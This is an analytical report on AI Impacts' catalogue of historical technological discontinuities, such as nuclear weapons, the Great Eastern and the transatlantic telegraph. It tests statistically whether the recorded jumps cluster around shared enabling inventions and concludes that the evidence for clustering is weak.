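# Do recorded technological discontinuities cluster around shared enabling inventions?

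## What has been recorded as a technological discontinuity?

A technological discontinuity is a development that takes some measure of technology far beyond the point that its earlier rate of progress would have reached by that date. Most measures rise gradually, as when the longest bridge in the world is succeeded by one slightly longer. Nuclear weapons are the best-known discontinuity. Explosive power per unit of weight had increased by a factor of about four in roughly a thousand years, then rose more than two-thousandfold in 1945.

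Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of artificial intelligence, compiled a catalogue of technological discontinuities. Its researchers examined 38 trends, each tracking one measured quantity over time, such as the longest bridge span in the world. Some of the discontinuities they found are close together in time. A ship several times the size of any before it and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic both date from 1858. The first intercontinental missile flew in 1957, the same year that someone first shot pellets into space. An invention used in several fields might explain such clusters, or the timing might be a coincidence. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the catalogue counts as a discontinuity and how reliable each entry is.

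### From artificial intelligence to ships and explosives

The catalogue grew out of a disagreement about whether AI capabilities would improve suddenly or gradually. The project's four main authors were Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. Grace's *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (2015) set out why some observers expected sudden jumps. A single insight can transform software, and a new algorithm can be put to use without building a factory. The ingredients of intelligence might turn out to be simple, and AI systems might also speed up the development of their successors.

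Grace did not try to settle the matter from these arguments. She argued that the answer determines which other evidence is worth having. If AI improves gradually, a forecaster can extrapolate from the current pace or watch how fast automation replaces workers, but those indicators would help much less in predicting when a leap will come.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) describes a plan to learn how often jumps occur in other technologies, use that frequency as a starting expectation for AI, and then adjust it for whatever makes AI different. The researchers also hoped to find circumstances that predict a jump. For instance, they wondered whether conceptual work jumps more often than other work, and whether a trend that has jumped once is more likely to jump again. Any technology with a usable series of past measurements could help, so the investigation included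 ships, bridges and bombs.

In August 2015, when AI Impacts (2015) offered rewards of about $50 to $500 for new examples of discontinuous progress, it knew of two good ones, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and one moderate one. Further suggestions came from this offer, questions on Facebook and Quora, private conversations, and Google Images searches for graphs with abrupt bends. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes the work as of December 2019, reports about ninety suggestions in all. About fifty of them had not been investigated, or not fully. Because the cases came from suggestions like these, the trends that AI Impacts did investigate are mostly ones that someone already suspected of being discontinuous.

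### How a jump becomes a number of years

AI Impacts measured discontinuities in years of progress, a common unit for comparing technologies as different as bridges and bombs. The calculation starts with choosing a measure, and one invention can affect several. A new cotton gin, a machine that strips the seeds from cotton fibre, might raise the weight of cotton that one worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of clean cotton, or change the number of injuries. The researchers chose measures that they could find data for and that people had some reason to care about. They left out contrived ones, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

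For each point on the chosen trend they then worked out three things: how far the new value exceeded the last one, how long that much progress would have taken at the old rate, and how much time had really gone by. In the project's own example the last measurement, five years ago, was 600 units, and the trend had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have in fact passed, so the development arrives 95 years early:

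(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

Subtracting the elapsed time is useful because it keeps the method from recording a jump when a trend stalls for a century and then makes up exactly a century's progress all at once.

Many trends grow by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, so the size of a jump is calculated from doublings. By Grace's estimate, explosive power per unit of weight had doubled fewer than two times in 1,100 years, and nuclear weapons then added more than eleven doublings at once. At over 550 years per doubling, that is more than 6,000 years of progress. A discontinuity's size in years always depends on the curve assumed for the earlier trend. If explosives were assumed to improve by a constant amount each year, the same jump would equal roughly three million years of progress.

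Researchers chose that curve by judgement. They generally assumed a straight line or an exponential, favoured the exponential in doubtful cases, and looked for a better fit only when the trend was very clearly neither. They calculated the rate as the average progress between the last data point and some earlier one, not necessarily the first in the series. They reconsidered the choice at every new point. They kept the old expectation after one jump, and expected the faster pace to continue only after two in a row.

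Two cases show how much the choice of trend curve can matter. The size of the Royal Navy's ships of the line, its largest sailing-era warships, and their successors fits a hyperbola, a curve that steepens toward a date at which it would rise without limit. The ships made 19 jumps between 1637 and 1876 when measured against straight lines and exponentials, but none when measured against the hyperbola. In telecommunications, measured by capacity multiplied by distance, optical fibre would have been 27 years ahead of an exponential trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) records no jump, because a steeper curve, on which the logarithm of capacity itself grows exponentially, fitted the data better. A second reason it gives is that the best copper cables and the first fibres probably differed by no more than a factor of two, or about six years of progress.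 The exclusion of fibre therefore looks reasonable, but the 19 naval jumps look weaker because the project counted them even though a curve that removes them was available.

The project sorts its results by size. A *moderate* discontinuity is 10 to 100 years ahead of the earlier trend, and a *large* one is at least 100 years ahead. A researcher also judged whether the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend, and called the discontinuity *robust* if it did. The *robust* label is needed because a sparse or erratic series can produce a very large figure for an advance that should not be surprising. Three large discontinuities, for example, are not robust. Columbus's second voyage counts as 1,465 years ahead of the trend in Atlantic crossing speed, but that trend had hardly begun. A balloon of 1803 counts as 1,693 years ahead in altitude, but there are very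 few earlier altitude records. The Washington Monument of 1884 counts as 106 years ahead of its trend, but the record it beat had stood since Lincoln Cathedral was completed in 1311.

### The totals, and the fifteen robust events

Of the 38 trends, which span about 21 areas of technology, 20 contain at least one discontinuity and 15 contain a large one. AI Impacts counts 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. These come from 63 distinct events, because one event can register on several trends, as the Pyramid of Djoser does on three overlapping measures of structure height. The number of events is the better figure for most purposes. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that anyone can define as many similar trends as they like, so the raw number of discontinuities means little by itself.

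Only 20 of the 88 discontinuities are robust. Of these, 14 are large and come from ten events, and six are moderate and come from another five events. The other 48 events departed from the researchers' best guess at the earlier trend, but those trends were too unclear for the departures to mean much.

The table below lists the fifteen robust events by date. The last column shows how many years ahead of the earlier trend each one was, by AI Impacts' calculations.

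| Date | Event | Trend | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Height of the tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern*, steamship | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1860 | HMS *Warrior*, British warship | Size of Royal Navy ships of the line | 77 by tonnage, 59 by displacement |
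| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1889 | Eiffel Tower | Height of the tallest freestanding structure then standing | 54 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, German long-range artillery | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers, and of military payloads, across the Atlantic | 351 |
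| 1931 | George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2, British aircraft | Airspeed record | 19 |
| 1957 | R-7, Soviet intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1957 | Pellets shot into space | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 35 |
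| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic compound | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |
| 2009 | Burj Khalifa, Dubai | Height of the tallest building | 90 |

Several of these figures depend on a narrow definition. The telegraph's lead is for a 140-character message. The 1858 cable took about sixteen hours to carry 98 words and failed within weeks, and Grace estimates that a steamship would have delivered any text longer than about 1,400 words sooner. The Eiffel Tower was 54 years ahead of the trend for structures still standing at the time. It was roughly 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, but Grace did not count that figure as robust because the trend had been nearly flat for so long. The pellets never came back down, so their altitude kept rising and the size of their lead depends on when it is measured. The researchers used the altitude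 reached after one day of travel.

No long series exists for the size of ships in general, so the researchers compared the *Great Eastern* with the navy's largest ships. They reasoned that the wider trend could not have been rising much faster than the naval one, because three years earlier the biggest ship in the world had been only about 4 percent larger than the biggest ship of the line. That reasoning seems sound, but it makes the *Great Eastern*'s result depend on the same doubtful curve as the warships' results. On the hyperbola, its lead drops from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

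The project's pages disagree in places. Grace's summary of April 2020 gives 37 trends at the start and 38 at the end. This report uses 38, as the main page does. The project's spreadsheet dates the telegraph cables to 1859 and 1867 and the missile and the pellets to 1958, apparently because it rounds dates to the nearest year and all four events happened in the second half of the year. The table gives the calendar years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* dates the Burj Khalifa to 2009 in one list and 2010 in another; the table uses 2009, as the main page does. The main page also lists six jumps in the displacement of naval ships, while Grace lists eight, and only eight is consistent with the total of 88.

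The main page describes five bridge jumps as robust, meaning that they survive slight changes to the extrapolation. Grace applied a stricter test, requiring a clear break with the past, and kept only the George Washington Bridge.

### Areas without a robust jump

The fifteen events come from ten of the 21 areas. In the other eleven the researchers found no robust discontinuity, though four of these areas did produce weaker ones:

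- **Light intensity.** Flashes made with argon gas in 1943 were about 1,000 years ahead, but of a sparse trend.
- **Book production.** The series has a point only every fifty or hundred years, so a lead of a century is not very surprising. It contains five jumps, including one at the time of the printing press.
- **Cotton gins.** Eli Whitney's famous machine of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead on doubtful data. Two obscure predecessors appear to be over a thousand years ahead each, which may only mean that records from before them are missing.
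- **Slow light**, the slowing of light as it passes through a medium. Jumps of 22 and 37 years in the 1990s depart from a trend with an unclear shape.

Whether land speed records contain a discontinuity depends on how the trend is drawn. They show no jump of ten years or more against a single straight line through the whole series, but four jumps of 12 to 25 years if the series is split into separate lines. The remaining areas are telecommunications, particle accelerators, syphilis, breech-loading rifles, image recognition and computer chess. Most people would count some of these as revolutions. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend for American syphilis deaths, which fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. Breech-loading rifles fired no faster than some other guns of their day.

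Image recognition and chess are the only two AI trends in the set. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, was at most a few years ahead of the earlier trend, and there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with. The rating of the best chess program rose so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that the 2008 rating stands out for being four years ahead of the trend.

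A finding of "no jump" applies only to the measure and period examined. For example, nuclear weapons greatly increased explosive power per unit of weight, but they do not appear to have made explosives clearly cheaper for the same effect. The research also covered many trends for only part of their history, so it could have missed earlier or later jumps.

### How reliable the entries are

AI Impacts expects many minor errors to remain in its data, based on how often its staff had already found and corrected them. The height records come mostly from Wikipedia lists that its staff did not verify extensively. *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* warns that its figures come from various online sources and have not been thoroughly checked. Since January 2023 the telecommunications page has carried a notice that it contains uncorrected errors, though AI Impacts thinks they probably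 do not change the page's conclusion.

Grace puts the altitude record before the Paris Gun at around one mile, but the project's table lists a balloon that reached 7,280 metres more than a century earlier. The 227-year figure was calculated from a 1914 gun that reached about 17 kilometres, so the mistake is in the text and the entry stands. Grace also says she is puzzled by the height of the ziggurat that precedes the Pyramid of Djoser in the record. Her data give it as 13 metres, and she suspects that the temple on top was about as tall again. Even if the figure were doubled, the pyramid would still be far taller, at 62.5 metres.

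The judgements behind the list are harder to check than the arithmetic. Someone had to decide where each trend began, what shape it had and whether a jump clearly broke with it, and the verdicts on robustness in the final summary are Grace's own. She expected that further work might change the list of robust events by one or two, and said she would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three. That is accurate enough for her purpose, which was to get a rough picture of how often very large jumps happen. Errors of that size matter more when looking for clusters, because the evidence for a cluster may be only two or three events in the same few years, and removing one can leave no cluster.

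## What would count as a cluster around a shared invention?

A cluster is two or more events that occur close together in time, belong to different trends, and depend on the same enabling invention. An enabling invention is one that later developments in several fields depend on, as satellites and long-range missiles depend on the liquid-fuel rocket.

A cluster requires jumps in at least two different measures that depend on the same invention and come close together in time. The telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 used the same invention and came eight years apart, but both improved the same measure, the speed of a short message across the Atlantic. The first nuclear weapons and the Lockheed Constellation, an airliner 25 years ahead of the trend in Atlantic crossing speed, both date from 1945 and belong to different trends, but the bomb depended on nuclear fission, which played no part in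 the airliner. The non-stop Atlantic flight of 1919 and the Fairey Delta 2's airspeed record of 1956 also belong to different trends and both needed the powered aeroplane, but they came 37 years apart.

How close in time events must be to count as a cluster is a matter of choice. Fourteen of the fifteen robust events took place between 1858 and 2009. Eleven of those fourteen have a neighbour within twenty years, and nine have one within ten. Ten years is probably the longest useful limit, and even then closeness alone is weak evidence. Identifying a cluster depends mostly on the requirements that the trends be distinct and the invention shared.

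### Counting each event once

The gap between AI Impacts' 88 discontinuities and its 63 events comes entirely from three areas, in which its researchers scored some events on several nearly identical measures:

| Area | Discontinuities | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Structure height | 25 | 13 |
| Ship size | 21 | 14 |
| Atlantic crossing speed | 16 | 10 |
| All other areas | 26 | 26 |
| Total | 88 | 63 |

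Columbus's second voyage counts three times, once each for the speed of messages, passengers and military payloads. In 1493 all three crossed the ocean by ship, so a faster ship raised all three trends by the same amount. Messages and passengers followed the same trend until the telegraph. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, payloads followed the passenger trend until 1957, and the two trends share five discontinuities. The steamship *Oregon* of 1884 counts twice, for passengers and payloads, because messages already travelled by cable. Concorde counts only for passengers, because missiles could already deliver payloads faster.

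The voyage would not belong in a cluster even if the three trends had been distinct, because no invention explains its speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* attributes the jump to ordinary variation in crossing times, the crew's experience, and Columbus knowing this time that his destination existed.

The height trends overlap similarly. AI Impacts tracked the tallest structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure ever built, and the tallest freestanding structure still standing at the time. In ancient Egypt these were all the same pyramid, so the Pyramid of Djoser counts three times. Later the records diverged, and a 1963 television mast counts only in the first trend because it relied on supporting cables. A fourth trend covers only buildings, and the Empire State Building appears in all four, more than any other event.

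Removing the duplicates also reduces the 14 large robust discontinuities to ten events:

- The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three, one on each of the measures of structure height.
- The *Great Eastern* accounts for two, one by cargo capacity and one by displacement.
- The 1919 flight accounts for two, one for passengers and one for payloads.
- The other seven events account for one each.

Among the moderate robust discontinuities the only duplicate is HMS *Warrior*, which counts by both tonnage and displacement.

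Grace prefers to count events, and treats the number of discontinuities as more meaningful as a share of the trends examined, because a researcher can always define another similar trend. AI Impacts' methodology page recommends against investigating a measure that is very close to one already known to jump. For example, if explosive power per gram has jumped, then explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to detonate the bomb has almost certainly jumped too. The researchers did not apply this advice strictly, since the catalogue includes four measures of height.

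Counting each event once would discard evidence of an invention's wide reach if a single machine had broken records in two unrelated fields. The table shows no such event in the catalogue. Every duplicate falls within a single field, whether height, ship size or Atlantic crossing.

To judge whether two trends are separate, it is better to check whether different kinds of machine held the two records beforehand than to look at whether they jumped together, which would be circular. Just before the jumps of 1957, rockets held the altitude record while aeroplanes held the record for carrying a payload across the Atlantic. A development that raised both would have been informative, because until then progress in one had not automatically meant progress in the other. Passenger speed and payload speed fail this test because the same kind of machine held both records throughout the period before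 1957.

Even when each event is counted only once, some neighbouring events belong to a single trend. The ten large robust events fall on only eight measures, because the two cables share one measure and the 1919 flight and the R-7 missile share another. The *Great Eastern* and HMS *Warrior* appeared two years apart, but the researchers measured both against the sizes of Royal Navy ships of the line, so the pair is not evidence that an invention affected two different fields.

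### Tying an event to an invention

Almost any two modern machines share an invention if one goes back far enough, so a shared invention alone does not make two neighbouring events a cluster. The Eiffel Tower and the R-7 both required metalworking, as did nearly everything else in the catalogue after the pyramids. But metalworking had been available for thousands of years, so it cannot explain why two events happened in the same decade.

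An event depends on an invention if the event could not have happened within about twenty years of its actual date without the invention, and if the invention was no more than a few decades old at the time. Twenty years is a compromise between an allowance of one year, which would make nearly every useful component count as essential because finding a replacement takes time, and one of two centuries, which would make almost none count because engineers would probably have found another way.

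Nuclear weapons easily pass this test. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and without fission nobody could have matched the bombs of 1945 by 1965, because chemical explosives were improving far too slowly.

A harder case is the second telegraph cable, which the *Great Eastern* laid in 1866. Grace thinks it unlikely that the ship's size made the cable possible. Other ships had laid the first cable, although the second was about twice as heavy. The prospect of laying cables might instead have helped to pay for the ship, but she knows of no evidence that anyone built it for that purpose. It seems likely that someone could have laid a lasting cable by 1886 without the *Great Eastern*, so under the rule the cable did not depend on the ship.

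Some verdicts will remain open to dispute because nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. But the rule makes the disagreement specific. Someone who thinks the cable needed the ship has to explain why no other vessel, or pair of vessels, could have laid it in the next two decades.

Economists who study growth use a related idea, the general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; journal version 1995) defines it as a technology that is used across many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in those sectors. Steam power and electricity are standard examples.

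An enabling invention does not have to be a general-purpose technology. Economists define that term by how widely a technology spreads over its whole life, whereas a cluster depends on whether particular events needed the invention at a particular time. Few industries use liquid-fuel rockets, but rockets could still produce a cluster if two events close together in time, in different trends, depended on them. Electricity is used in nearly every industry, but it is too old to explain why two recent events happened close together.

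The two ideas come closest in a later review of the literature. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017), in *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy*, identify six characteristics of a general-purpose technology:

- It develops together with a group of supporting technologies, as computers help engineers to design better chips for computers.
- It makes many further inventions possible.
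- Some of those inventions change economic, social or political life.
- It has no close substitutes.
- It has applications across much of the economy.
- It starts out crude and grows more complex.

Having no close substitutes is nearly the same requirement as the twenty-year rule. It means that no other combination of technologies could do the job, and that the systems using the technology would not work without it. Bekar and colleagues use this requirement to answer the economic historian Alexander Field, who doubted that general-purpose technologies are a useful category. Field observed that the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and small effects. They reply that the pen is not a general-purpose technology because it has many close substitutes, and that their theory allows other inventions to have large effects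 too. The requirement also matters for clusters, because an invention can be famous, useful and widespread without being necessary to a given event.

Bekar and colleagues also argue for defining these technologies by their technical characteristics and treating their economic effects as a question to investigate. Anyone looking for clusters should take the same precaution. If an invention counted as enabling because several trends jumped soon after it, clusters would be guaranteed by definition.

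Deciding whether an invention was recent is hard because general-purpose technologies develop gradually. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but that the date it became one is open to argument. With up to forty years of uncertainty, the same invention could count as new or old. It is safer to date an invention from its first working version, even if that version had little practical use. That dates powered aeroplanes to 1903, when they could fly only a few hundred feet.

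### Other reasons for events to fall close together

A shared invention is only one of several things that can bring events close together, and each of the alternatives leaves different evidence.

A war can create **shared demand** by prompting governments to pay for many things at once, including things that had been possible for years. Grace suggests that this may explain the Paris Gun of 1918, an inaccurate gun with a small payload that Germany wanted mainly to damage the morale of Parisians. An army might have been able to build something similar earlier but had no reason to. The following year, two British airmen, John Alcock and Arthur Brown, crossed the Atlantic in a modified bomber, competing for a *Daily Mail* prize that had been suspended during the war. The war could have brought the two events close together even if they had no recent invention in common. A sign of shared demand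 is that the technology needed was available before anyone wanted to use it.

Governments at war can also fund the enabling invention itself. The Manhattan Project, which produced the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. When demand and an invention both played a part, evidence for one doesn't count against the other, and we still have to use the twenty-year rule to decide whether the events needed the invention.

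One ambitious engineer, investor or firm can be behind several projects that have little technology in common. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, and the businessman Cyrus West Field led all five attempts to lay an Atlantic cable between 1857 and 1866. Grace thinks Field's persistence may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years. She also wonders whether the period unusually favoured people with expensive, risky plans, which would be a common cause other than an invention.

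Grace also credits Brunel with designing *Warrior*, but she describes it as an earlier ship whose discontinuity was not robust. In her list, *Warrior* dates from 1860, two years after the *Great Eastern*, and its discontinuity is robust. She may have been thinking of a different ship, so her attribution is poor evidence that one designer produced both discontinuities.

A new approach can produce several jumps in quick succession on the same measure. Three discontinuities in the highest superconducting temperature came between 1986 and 1988, all from a newly discovered family of ceramic materials. AI Impacts found that the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the second discontinuity, compared with 0.41 before.

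Runs of discontinuities in a single trend are common. Grace noticed sharp changes in the growth rate of 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes happened at the same time as a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that someone should check. The method of measurement probably adds to these runs, because the expected rate stays the same after a single jump, so a second advance at the new pace can also count as a discontinuity. A run of this kind is a real sign of fast progress in one field, but it isn't evidence that the invention reached any other.

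Unrelated events sometimes happen in the same year by coincidence, as the atomic bomb and the Constellation's crossing did in 1945. Neither event's history would contain evidence that the timing was a coincidence, so the way to assess it is to calculate how often unrelated events would fall as close together as these did.

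## Are the recorded dates closer together than chance would put them?

Since 1850, seven pairs of robust events have come within two years of each other. Unrelated events would produce between two and three such pairs on average. At gaps of five or ten years, the number of pairs looks consistent with chance, and the excess at two years depends on a few entries that are open to doubt.

To judge whether the dates are unusually close, we need a null model, which describes what the record would look like if nothing connected the events. The simplest one assumes that each event was equally likely to fall in any year of the period and that no event's date influenced another's. Even then, some events will fall close together, because random dates are rarely evenly spaced. We did the calculations below for this report, using AI Impacts' dates.

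### Pairs of robust events

Fourteen of the fifteen robust events happened after 1850. They form 91 pairs, so a few close pairs are likely whatever the cause. The period used here is the 171 calendar years from 1850 through 2020, the year of the catalogue's last major update.

Two events can fall in 171 × 171 = 29,241 equally likely combinations of years. Both fall in the same year in 171 of these, one year apart in 340, and two years apart in 338. That makes 849 combinations with a gap of two years or less, so the chance that any one pair is this close is 849 ÷ 29,241, or about 2.9 percent. Multiplying by 91 pairs gives an expected 2.6 close pairs. The other figures in the table use the same calculation with different gaps. The last two columns repeat it for the nine events since 1850 that were both large and robust, which make 36 pairs.

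| Gap between events | Expected pairs, all 14 | Recorded pairs, all 14 | Expected pairs, 9 large | Recorded pairs, 9 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year or less | 1.6 | 5 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 2 years or less | 2.6 | 7 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 5 years or less | 5.8 | 7 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 10 years or less | 10.8 | 10 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 20 years or less | 20.5 | 16 | 8.1 | 8 |

The seven closest pairs come from three groups of neighbours:

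- The *Great Eastern*, the first telegraph cable and HMS *Warrior*, from 1858 to 1860, make three pairs.
- The Paris Gun and the non-stop Atlantic flight, in 1918 and 1919, make one.
- The Fairey Delta 2, the R-7 missile and the pellets, in 1956 and 1957, make three.

No pair of dates is three, four or five years apart, although about three such pairs would be expected by chance, so the excess nearly disappears by the five-year row. By twenty years there are fewer pairs than expected, partly because the list has no discontinuities between the Eiffel Tower in 1889 and the Paris Gun in 1918, or between 1957 and 1987.

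Small differences in dating don't affect the main result. AI Impacts' *cases of discontinuous technological progress* dates the R-7 to 1958 instead of 1957, but using that date still leaves seven pairs within two years of each other. The boundaries of the period matter slightly more. Starting the period in 1800 would lower the expected number of such pairs to 2.0, while limiting it to the years from the first event to the last, 1858 to 2009, would raise the number to 3.0.

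### How much the two-year excess depends on

If the pairs were independent, seven or more would turn up by chance about 2 percent of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher, because three events in quick succession create three close pairs. Quoting only the two-year result also overstates the evidence, because the table covers five gaps and nobody had a reason beforehand to prefer two years to five or ten. The most striking of several results will look this unusual by chance more than 2 percent of the time.

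Among the large events, two pairs fall within two years of each other, only slightly more than the one expected by chance. The other five close pairs all include a moderate event (*Warrior*, the Fairey Delta 2 or the pellets). The Fairey Delta 2 and the pellets have the two smallest leads on the list, so a somewhat stricter standard for discontinuities would have excluded both.

The pellets are also the entry that the researchers came closest to missing. In October 1957 the scientist Fritz Zwicky used a rocket and shaped explosive charges to fire pellets about a centimetre across away from the Earth, and at least one apparently went into orbit around the sun. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) notes that accounts of spaceflight seldom mention the episode. The researchers did not at first think to look for it, and might easily have missed it if they had considered only space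 probes.

Without the pellets, the list has thirteen events and 78 pairs. In five of these pairs, the events are within two years of each other, compared with 2.3 expected by chance. If the pairs were independent, as assumed before, chance would produce five or more about 8 percent of the time.

Dropping the pellets may be too strict a test, though, because the altitude record probably jumped in the late 1950s even if the pellets weren't responsible. Other objects began entering orbit around the sun in 1959, and if the researchers had overlooked the pellets, they would probably have recorded one of those as the jump instead. An event in 1959 would be within two years of the R-7 but not of the Fairey Delta 2, which would leave six close pairs.

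*Warrior*'s jump disappears if naval ship size followed the hyperbola described earlier. Without *Warrior* and the pellets, three close pairs remain. Chance would produce 1.9 on average, and three or more about three times in ten.

A later addition to the catalogue shows how easily the result can change in the other direction. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) tracks the greatest height reached by a person, and finds that Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight of April 1961 was 23 years ahead of the trend set by rocket aircraft. AI Impacts calls this jump robust, but notes that the lead would shrink to five years for a forecaster who relied on the recent progress of the X-15, an American rocket plane. AI Impacts preferred the longer trend because the X-15 had set only two records by then, one of them two weeks before Gagarin's flight.

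Gagarin's flight came four years after the R-7 and the pellets and five years after the Fairey Delta 2. Adding it creates no new pairs within two years, but it raises the number within five years from seven to ten, against an expected 6.6. This one event therefore produces an excess at five years, where there had been hardly any. The number within ten years becomes 13, against an expected 12.5.

Events in a cluster must also come from different trends, which rules out four pairs: the *Great Eastern* and *Warrior*, the two telegraph cables, the Atlantic flight and the R-7, and the Paris Gun and the pellets. Of these pairs, only the two ships are within two years of each other. Removing all four leaves 87 pairs, six of which are within two years.

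The table below collects the results for gaps of two years or less.

| Version of the list | Expected pairs | Recorded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 robust events | 2.6 | 7 |
| Only pairs from different trends | 2.5 | 6 |
| A spacecraft of 1959 instead of the pellets | 2.6 | 6 |
| Without the pellets | 2.3 | 5 |
| Without the pellets and *Warrior* | 1.9 | 3 |
| With Gagarin's flight added | 3.0 | 7 |

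Every version has more close pairs than expected by chance, but the versions reuse nearly all the same events, so they are not independent evidence. One entry probably doesn't account for the whole excess, but the excess is too small to establish that anything connected the events.

### All events since 1900, by decade

AI Impacts' full list, which adds many events that were not robust, has 27 distinct events between 1900 and 2009. That is enough to count by decade, though the trends for the added events are less clear.

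| Decade | Events | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| 1900s | 2 | Singer Building, Metropolitan Life Tower |
| 1910s | 2 | Paris Gun, non-stop Atlantic flight |
| 1920s | 0 | |
| 1930s | 3 | George Washington Bridge, Empire State Building, Focke-Wulf Condor airliner |
| 1940s | 6 | Niobium nitride superconductor, two V-2 rocket flights, argon flash, nuclear weapons, Lockheed Constellation |
| 1950s | 3 | Fairey Delta 2, R-7, pellets |
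| 1960s | 1 | KVLY television mast |
| 1970s | 2 | Concorde, SR-71 spy plane |
| 1980s | 3 | Three ceramic superconductors |
| 1990s | 3 | Akashi Kaikyo Bridge, two methods of slowing light |
| 2000s | 2 | Taipei 101, Burj Khalifa |

The 1940s stand out with six events and the 1920s with none. To see whether such differences are surprising, we can divide the variance of the counts, which measures how widely they spread around their mean, by the mean. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, this ratio should be close to 1. A ratio well above 1, called overdispersion, means that events crowd into some periods more than independent timing would explain. A ratio well below 1 means that they are more evenly spaced than chance would make them.

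The 27 events span eleven decades, an average of 2.45 per decade. The variance is 2.27, so the variance-to-mean ratio is 0.93, which shows no sign of overdispersion. Random timing would produce a ratio at least this high about half the time. With only eleven decades, the ratio would have to reach about 1.8 for that probability to fall below one in twenty.

Chance alone would produce a peak like the one in the 1940s fairly often. The probability of six or more events in a decade named in advance is about 3 percent, but the probability that at least one of the eleven decades would have that many is about 30 percent. An empty decade is even less surprising, since at least one would appear about 60 percent of the time.

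The peak also splits if the decades start in 1905, 1915 and so on. Five events then fall between 1935 and 1944 and only two between 1945 and 1954, and the ratio drops to about 0.8. Only one of the six events of the 1940s, the first nuclear weapons, was robust. The count may also be incomplete, because AI Impacts reports eight jumps in bridge span on its main page but only five in its full list. Three more bridges could raise or lower the ratio, depending on when they opened.

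Counting by decade could hide short bursts of events, because two events a year apart look no closer than two events nine years apart. Applying the pair test to the same 27 events avoids this. They make 351 pairs, and 21 of these lie within two years, against an expected 14.4 for the years 1900 to 2020. That looks like bunching, but much of it comes from repeated jumps in one trend:

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Expected within 2 years | Recorded within 2 years |
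|---|---|---|---|
| Same trend | 38 | 1.6 | 6 |
| Different trends | 313 | 12.8 | 15 |

Of the six close pairs in the first row, three are among the ceramic superconductors. The other three are the V-2 flights, the two early skyscrapers, and Concorde and the SR-71. As noted earlier, the scoring method makes such runs more likely. Only pairs from different trends could belong to a cluster, and there are about two more close pairs of this kind than expected, which is well within the range of chance.

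This larger set therefore weakens the case that the robust events are bunched. If shared inventions often produced jumps in different fields within a year or two, we would expect to see some bunching with the weaker jumps included, unless errors in the less reliable trends have hidden it.

### Where the assumption of even timing fails

The null model assumes that researchers were equally likely to find an event in any year. That is clearly wrong over long periods, because measurements from before 1800 are scarce. AI Impacts could assess a development only if there were at least two earlier measurements for comparison, and it excluded cases where it suspected that earlier records were missing. The search for jumps in altitude begins in 1783, when ballooning began to leave regular records.

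Counting the same events by century shows the effect clearly. From the fifteenth century to the twentieth, the counts are 2, 3, 0, 7, 19 and 25. The variance is about eleven times the mean, which would be extreme overdispersion if the record were equally complete throughout. In her summary for AI Impacts, Grace suggests that the concentration after 1800 may come from better data, faster technological progress, or both.

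Starting the analysis in 1900 removes much of this problem. If it starts in 1800 instead, some of the problem returns, and the ratio for decades rises from 0.93 to about 1.3. Random timing would still produce a ratio that high about one time in five. Nine events fall in the 1850s and 1860s, but six of them are jumps in ship size, which mostly disappear if the hyperbola is the right curve.

AI Impacts also followed its trends over different periods, which could create close pairs of dates without any shared cause. Its ship series ends in 1876, its message speeds end in 1929, its airspeed series runs from 1903 to 1976, and its superconductor series ends in 1993. Two ship dates that must both fall between 1850 and 1876 have about an 18 percent chance of landing within two years of each other, compared with 2.9 percent for two events that could fall anywhere in the full period.

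We can measure the effect of uneven coverage by repeating the first pair test with each event restricted to the years in which researchers followed its trend. Some pairs become more likely to fall close together, while others, such as a ship and an airspeed record, can no longer do so. These changes mostly cancel out, and the expected number of pairs within two years rises only from 2.6 to about 3.0. Uneven coverage therefore explains little of the excess among the robust events.

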